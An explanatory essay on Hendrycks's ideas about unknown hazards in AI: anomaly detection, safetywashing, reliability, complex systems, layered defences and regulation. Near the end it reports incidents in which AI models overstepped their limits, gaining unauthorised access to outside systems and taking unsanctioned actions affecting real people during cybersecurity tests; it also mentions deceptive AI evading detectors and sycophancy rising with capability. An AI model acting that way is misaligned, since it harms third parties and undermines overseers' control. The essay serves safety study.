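These tests used one anomaly for every five ordinary images. At that ratio, about two-thirds of the alarms from a detector with a 9.5% false-alarm rate are correct. Real anomalies may be far rarer. If one input in 10,000 is anomalous, the same detector will raise 95 correct alarms and about 95,000 false ones per million inputs, so only about one alarm in a thousand will be genuine. Hendrycks and colleagues warned in 2021 that false alarms lead operators to stop paying attention.

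A deeper objection to this method is that uncertainty and unfamiliarity are different things. A classifier trained on many images of dogs and wolves may still be uncertain which of the two a blurred photograph of a husky shows. It may also give "wolf" a high probability when shown a strange object that happens to have the features it uses to recognise wolves. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) makes this case against detectors built on classifiers, and argues that training on outliers does not remove the problem. The results for Outlier Exposure show that uncertainty can still be a useful sign of unfamiliarity, but they do not guarantee that it will reveal an anomaly whose features match a familiar class.

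### Whether safety improves with accuracy

Hendrycks and Mazeika plotted the accuracy of ImageNet models against how well they detected anomalies. Among models trained in the ordinary way, the more accurate ones tended to detect anomalies better. But some methods improved detection without much change in accuracy, which suggests that detection is worth researching separately.

In the *PixMix* experiments, Mixup, a popular training method that blends pairs of photographs and their labels, improved accuracy but worsened anomaly detection. It reduced the error rate on clean ImageNet photographs from 23.9% to 22.7%. It also lowered the anomaly detection score from 79.7 to 72.2, which a developer who looked only at accuracy would have missed.

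Hendrycks and Mazeika therefore recommend that safety researchers measure a method's effect on general capabilities as well as on safety. More capable models may avoid some accidents, but they can also do more harm, so an improvement that comes only from greater capability has a mixed effect.

In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart, Hendrycks and colleagues applied this idea to safety benchmarks. They gave each of 26 chat models a single capabilities score based on its results on a dozen ordinary benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics and medicine. Then they calculated how closely the models' ranking on each safety benchmark matched their ranking on capabilities. The correlation was 81% for TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, but −67% for a test of sycophancy, so the more capable models were more inclined to tell users what they wanted to hear.

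"Safetywashing" means presenting gains in capability as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues mention robustness to distribution shift, or differences between a model's training data and the data it meets in use, as a research area that may not be distinct enough from general capabilities. ImageNet-C measures this robustness. Applying their rank correlation to the seven networks in the original ImageNet-C results, with accuracy on clean photographs as the measure of capability, gives about 93%. Seven old networks are a small sample, but the result suggests that a good score on ImageNet-C mostly shows that a network is good at recognising images.

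A method can still do better than this trend. Moving from ResNet-18 to the larger ResNet-50 reduced the clean error rate by 6.3 percentage points and the ImageNet-C score by 8 points. PixMix reduced the clean error rate by only 1.3 percentage points but lowered the ImageNet-C score by 12.4 points. Such benchmarks can therefore reveal real gains in robustness if researchers also report accuracy.

### The change of emphasis

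Black swan robustness soon became less prominent in Hendrycks's lists of problems. In 2022, he co-wrote a new list for the Effective Altruism Forum in which the only problem under "Robustness" is adversarial robustness, which concerns opponents who deliberately search for a system's weaknesses. The list puts unknown unknowns under anomaly detection. The appendix to his 2022 paper with Mazeika makes the same division, and the robustness chapter of the 2024 textbook has no section on black swan robustness.

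The online course described in *Announcing the Introduction to ML Safety course* has a lecture on black swan robustness, and Hendrycks and Mazeika still say that robustness research helps systems withstand black swans. But the new arrangement relies more on detectors, so it depends more on warnings coming in time to be useful.

### Mild tests and late warnings

In *My Thoughts on the ML Safety Course*, an engineer from the oil and gas industry who took the course praises its emphasis on black swans. But the engineer found no "particularly extreme stressors" in the material, which seemed much the same as the material on adversarial attacks. The criticism is fair, because a black swan in Hendrycks's sense must have a very large impact, and mistaking a blurred goldfish for something else is not a catastrophe.

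The people running the ImageNet-C test chose all 15 of its corruptions, so the corruptions are unknown unknowns only to the model. The experiments can still show whether preparing a model for some surprises helps it handle others. PixMix and Outlier Exposure both provide evidence that it does, at least for images.

The engineer also doubted that techniques for image classifiers would help with much more powerful systems. Thomas Woodside, who helped create the course, agreed that this was unclear but replied that the techniques can give insight into what general robustness requires. That is a reasonable defence of early research, but the insight may not apply to a system that makes plans and acts on them.

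The engineer also complained that monitoring identifies hazards only after a system is in use. In a comment on a different part of the review, Woodside noted that a detector could recognise situations where an AI system would be dangerous and stop people from using it there. The 2022 problem list includes a blunter version: "By the time something is going wrong, we are already dead." Hendrycks and his co-author argue that detectors could catch AI systems that are already causing harm on a smaller scale, and want warnings with "substantial lead time".

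The possible lead time depends on the hazard. A detector that scans hospital samples for new pathogens, one of the uses they suggest, might give health officials days or weeks to respond. The Flash Crash left only minutes, so an alarm would have had to halt trading automatically. A deceptive AI system might give no warning, because it would try to look normal. The problem list acknowledges that researchers have paid little attention to anomalies that someone is trying to disguise. Detection therefore works best against accidents that develop slowly, but the dangers that worry Hendrycks most may be fast and deliberate.

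### Driverless cars since 2021

Driverless cars have improved a lot since Hendrycks and his co-authors used them to illustrate the long tail. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, has found that its cars are in far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers. The problems in the stop-sign examples did not prevent such cars from becoming safer than people on ordinary roads.

But such a car might meet a construction closure on a freeway, where police officers are holding back traffic. The driver then has to understand that the usual rules do not apply, as with the upside-down stop sign in the traffic officer's hand.

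A low crash rate does not show how well the car would cope with the unexpected, because an average over many miles mostly reflects common kinds of crash and is much less informative about rare ones. A car's past driving is also a weaker guide to how it will perform on new kinds of road.

Crash rates per mile also don't capture the risk that many cars will make the same mistake. Human drivers differ, so when one misreads a closure, the next may not, whereas cars that run the same software can all misread it in the same way. A fleet can therefore be safer than human drivers on an average day and still be vulnerable to one unusual situation that affects many cars at once.

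## Preparing organisations and society for hazards nobody has named

Sturdier models and better detectors protect mainly against failures in AI systems themselves. Hendrycks also borrows methods from safety engineering for the companies that run these systems and the societies that depend on them. The starting point is a longer version of the risk equation, which Hendrycks and Mazeika gave in 2022:

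Risk = hazard × exposure × vulnerability / ability to cope

"Hazard" here covers how common and how severe a danger is. Exposure is how much people come into contact with it, vulnerability is how easily it harms them, and ability to cope is how well they recover. The multiplication sign "merely indicates interaction", so the equation is a guide to what reduces risk rather than a formula for calculating it. A chemical company, for example, can reduce the risk of a leak by using less dangerous chemicals (hazard), building far from towns (exposure) or giving its workers protective clothing (vulnerability).

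People at risk have some control over their exposure, vulnerability and ability to cope, so they can improve all three without knowing what will go wrong. A hospital with spare beds will cope better with an epidemic, a train crash or a disaster nobody predicted. But many protections work only against specific hazards, and a chemical suit is no help in an earthquake. Preparing for unnamed hazards therefore means looking for measures that, like spare beds, help in many kinds of disaster.

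Hendrycks and Mazeika add that if people lose control of a powerful AI system, their ability to cope may be zero. The equation divides by that ability, so the risk would be infinite. The equation then can't rank such dangers, because a catastrophe with a one-in-ten chance and one with a one-in-a-billion chance both come out as infinite.

### Nines of reliability

Engineers often describe very reliable systems by counting the nines in a percentage. If a system works with probability p, its number of nines is:

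k = −log10(1 − p)

A system that is 90% reliable has one nine of reliability, and one that is 99.99% reliable has four. Each extra nine cuts the failure rate to a tenth. Suppose a driverless car gets 99.9% of its decisions right (three nines) and its mistakes are independent. On a journey of 1,000 decisions, it has a 63% chance of making at least one mistake. A fourth nine reduces that to about 10%. The scale doesn't measure how much harm each failure does, so a chess program and a car can both have three nines even though the car is far more dangerous.

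Hendrycks and Mazeika argue that one more nine of reliability against existential catastrophe would make civilisation last ten times as long on average. For example, civilisation would last an average of 100 centuries if the chance of such a catastrophe were 1% per century, and 1,000 centuries if it were 0.1%.

They acknowledge that this is a simplification. It assumes a Poisson process, in which catastrophes occur at random at a constant average rate. Suppose instead that nearly all the danger falls in one period, such as the development of very powerful AI, and that civilisation will last a very long time if it survives. If an extra nine reduces the danger in that period from 10% to 1%, the chance of survival rises from 90% to 99%. The average lifetime then grows by a tenth, which is still a lot of time but much less than a tenfold gain.

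The tenfold gain also requires reducing every existential risk at once. If AI and all other dangers each carry a 1% risk per century, adding a nine of safety for AI alone cuts its risk to 0.1% and lengthens the average time before a catastrophe from about 50 centuries to about 91.

More fundamentally, the formula needs a probability of failure, which nobody has for hazards they have not thought of. Suppose engineers calculate that known hazards will make a system fail once in 10,000 uses, which is four nines, but hazards they missed will make it fail once in 1,000. The system then has about three nines, and eliminating every known hazard would barely change that. Hendrycks and Mazeika accept that unknown unknowns make total reliability impossible. Their advice to keep adding nines is sensible, but any published number of nines covers only failures that someone has predicted or already seen.

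### Why complex systems produce surprises

Hendrycks expects surprises from AI because he sees both AI models and the organisations around them as complex systems, in which many parts interact to produce behaviour that nobody could in practice predict by studying the parts separately. A hundred army ants placed on the ground walk in circles until they die, but tens of thousands behave almost like a single intelligent animal. Language models have likewise suddenly gained abilities, such as three-digit arithmetic, when developers trained them with more computing power.

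Complex systems can also fail when every part works. NASA's Mars Polar Lander crashed in 1999 because sensors in its legs falsely signalled a landing when the legs unfolded, and the software switched off the thrusters too early. Engineers who tested the sensors, legs and software separately might have found nothing wrong.

Hendrycks concludes that making AI safe will take some trial and error, much as researchers have to test drugs on patients because theory cannot predict every effect. This seems to conflict with his warning against waiting for accidents and then fixing the causes. His answer is to experiment on a small scale and expand cautiously, for example by tripling the computing power for each new training run rather than increasing it tenfold. A thousandfold increase would then take seven steps instead of three, and developers could check the model after each one. But he also warns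 that a system that is safe when small may not be safe when large.

Hendrycks suspects that AI has hidden hazards because it is new, complex and connected to many parts of society. These are general warning signs for tail events and black swans, as is accelerating progress, which makes people meet unfamiliar circumstances more often. Tight connections make large accidents more likely, but people may foresee them. Operators of an electricity grid, for example, know that a blackout can spread. Surprises are more likely when a technology is complex and new, though a surprise in a new video game does little harm. The most worrying combination is a new and complex technology that is already connected to much of society. This is a reason to track how many important systems depend on AI, as well as how capable the models are.

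### Looking for hazards in advance

Some of Hendrycks's remedies are ways of discovering hazards before they cause harm. To expand their "safety imagination", people ask "what if" questions and challenge their assumptions about what could go wrong and which emergency procedures would still work. Horizon scanning means watching for threats that are still distant, and Hendrycks suggests AI could help by running detailed simulations. In red teaming, people think like attackers and look for ways to misuse or sabotage a system, then ask the organisation how it would respond.

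These exercises cannot reveal a danger that no participant can imagine, but rehearsing for one emergency can expose weaknesses that would matter in others, such as an outdated contact list or confusion over who has the authority to shut a system down.

Hendrycks also advises organisations to "plan to plan". They can decide how the right people would meet and agree on a response to an unknown event, even though they cannot work out the details of that response in advance. A government could decide who may order a company to switch off an AI model, for example, without knowing why that might be necessary.

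Researchers call organisations that run dangerous technology with few accidents, such as air traffic control and aircraft carriers, "high reliability organisations". Their staff study near misses, practise dealing with unfamiliar problems and can raise an alarm whatever their rank. Hendrycks reports the objection that the standard examples understand their technology almost completely and have changed their processes little in decades. AI developers have neither advantage. They can easily copy the reporting of near misses, but they may learn less from it if next year's model fails in different ways.

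### Limiting harm from any cause

Other remedies limit the damage whatever the cause. One is the fail-safe, which keeps a system safe when it breaks down. The tension in a lift's cables holds its brakes open, so if the cables snap, the brakes clamp shut. The designer doesn't need to know whether rust, sabotage or a manufacturing fault will break the cables. For AI, Hendrycks suggests a component that stops a system from acting when its confidence in its own decisions falls too low, or a switch that shuts off every copy. Stopping a chatbot this way works well, but suddenly shutting off an AI system that controls a power grid could be dangerous.

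The principle of least privilege is to give each person or AI system only the access it needs for its task. An AI system that cannot reach the internet or confidential files cannot misuse them, whatever it is trying to do. Restricting access also makes the system less useful, since an assistant that cannot read someone's email cannot answer it.

Loose coupling means leaving slack between the parts of a system so that failures spread slowly. Air traffic controllers schedule extra time between landings on the same runway so they can correct errors. Deploying a new technology slowly provides slack on a larger scale, because fewer people depend on it when its first problems appear.

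Hendrycks also recommends several layers of defence. In his example, a developer trains a model to refuse harmful requests, gives it an "artificial conscience" and has other AI systems watch for bad behaviour. If each layer stops 90% of the dangers that reach it, only one in 1,000 gets through all three. That figure assumes the layers fail independently, like the two safety valves in Hansson's example. If all three layers share a weakness that lets 1% of the dangers through, the total rises to about 11 in 1,000. A shared weakness is especially likely when the developer never thought of the danger.

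Hendrycks says that prevention is generally more efficient than cure, though designers should include both. Cure matters more for unnamed hazards, because preventing an accident usually requires some idea of its cause. The Titanic had watertight compartments to keep it afloat but too few lifeboats for everyone on board, and more lifeboats would have been useful whatever sank the ship. But human extinction would leave nobody to rescue, so only measures that stop an accident from growing can help against it.

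### When safeguards add to the danger

Normal Accident Theory, a school of thought in safety research, holds that accidents are inevitable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. Safeguards can increase the risk because they add complexity. For example, operators with several monitoring systems may receive contradictory instructions and not know which to follow.

Well-meant rules can backfire too. The organisers of the 1994 Caribbean Cup, a football tournament, wanted fewer draws, so they made goals in extra time count double. Barbados needed to beat Grenada by two goals and was leading 2–1 near the end. Its players therefore tried to score in their own goal to level the score and force extra time, when one goal would put them two ahead.

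Hendrycks acknowledges this problem and advises designers to avoid too much complexity. Least privilege and loose coupling look better than most safeguards in this respect because they remove connections, though someone still has to set up the restrictions correctly.

Two sets of accidents in 2026 show how this can go wrong. They happened after Hendrycks published his textbook, so the comparison with his principles is not his own. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which the company's Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet.

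The plan followed the principle of least privilege, but the set-up did not enforce it. As is standard in such tests, the models ran without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic gives its released models. This left fewer layers of defence, so isolation mattered more. The same outside partner had built all four tests, so they were not independent of one another.

Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 test transcripts and found three of the incidents. Staff found the fourth in August, about seven months after it happened, while gathering transcripts for an outside review. The company then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious. Keeping records is a good general precaution because people can search them later for a problem they had not thought of at the time, although a search months afterwards cannot stop an intrusion.

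In the other case, the UK government's AI Security Institute deliberately gave a model called Claude Mythos 5 internet access and asked it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of the 43 runs. Restricting its access could have prevented this without anyone having to predict what it would do, and the institute no longer provides internet access as standard. But testers then learn less about how a model would behave with real access, which many users will give it.

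These accidents were not complete surprises. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes them to a failure of operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The company had described both faults in earlier reports on its models. In a "what if" exercise, staff might well have asked what such a model would do if its simulation turned out to be connected to the internet. But that question is easy to pick out in hindsight, and an organisation can ask thousands of others.

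### Testing and regulating broad precautions

It is hard to tell whether broad precautions work. Hendrycks and Mazeika argue that researchers should not have to link every safety measure to a specific failure, because factors such as safety culture and competition influence accidents indirectly. That is reasonable, but people could use it to justify measures that achieve nothing.

Hendrycks's textbook gives the example of a crowded party where guests keep spilling drinks. The organiser can move the party to a bigger room instead of asking the clumsiest guests to be careful. Nobody can say which spills the move prevented, but the organiser can count whether there are fewer. Organisations can measure precautions against minor AI accidents in the same way. They can't do this for catastrophes that have never happened, so they have to rely on indirect evidence from near misses and drills.

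In *Algorithmic Black Swans* (2024), the legal scholar Noam Kolt proposes tests of this kind for regulation. Kolt argues that AI companies invest too little in safety because they do not bear the full cost of harm to society. Regulators face a dilemma that David Collingridge described in 1980: they cannot foresee a technology's effects early in its life, and by the time they can, so much of the economy depends on it that changing it is slow and expensive.

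Kolt offers five principles that regulators can follow without knowing beforehand which danger they are looking for. They should try to anticipate large-scale harm, use a variety of strategies that will not all fail together, choose strategies that still work as AI spreads, keep testing new ones, and give extra weight to the worst outcomes. To help regulators anticipate harm, Kolt suggests monitoring what the most advanced systems can do, requiring companies to disclose audits, and protecting whistleblowers.

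Kolt illustrates the testing with an imagined government scheme that rewards people who find flaws in high-risk AI systems. Officials would randomly assign participants to groups with different rewards and see which rewards produced the most useful reports. Then they would secretly plant flaws in some systems and check whether anyone found them. This would measure how well the scheme works on flaws unknown to the searchers. But officials can plant only flaws they have thought of, a limitation the test shares with the corrupted photographs in ImageNet-C.

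To add variety, Kolt favours letting private auditing firms compete for AI companies' business under government supervision. Competing auditors may notice different problems. But they may also compete by being lenient, since a company would prefer an auditor that approves its product, so the scheme depends on how well the government checks their work.

Kolt thinks the most significant costs and benefits of regulating AI are probably unknown unknowns, which nobody can quantify, and warns that regulation could stifle valuable innovation. Giving extra weight to the worst outcomes shows regulators whether to be stricter or more lenient, but not by how much. For example, patients could die if an AI system that diagnoses disease fails, but others could die if regulators hold it back.
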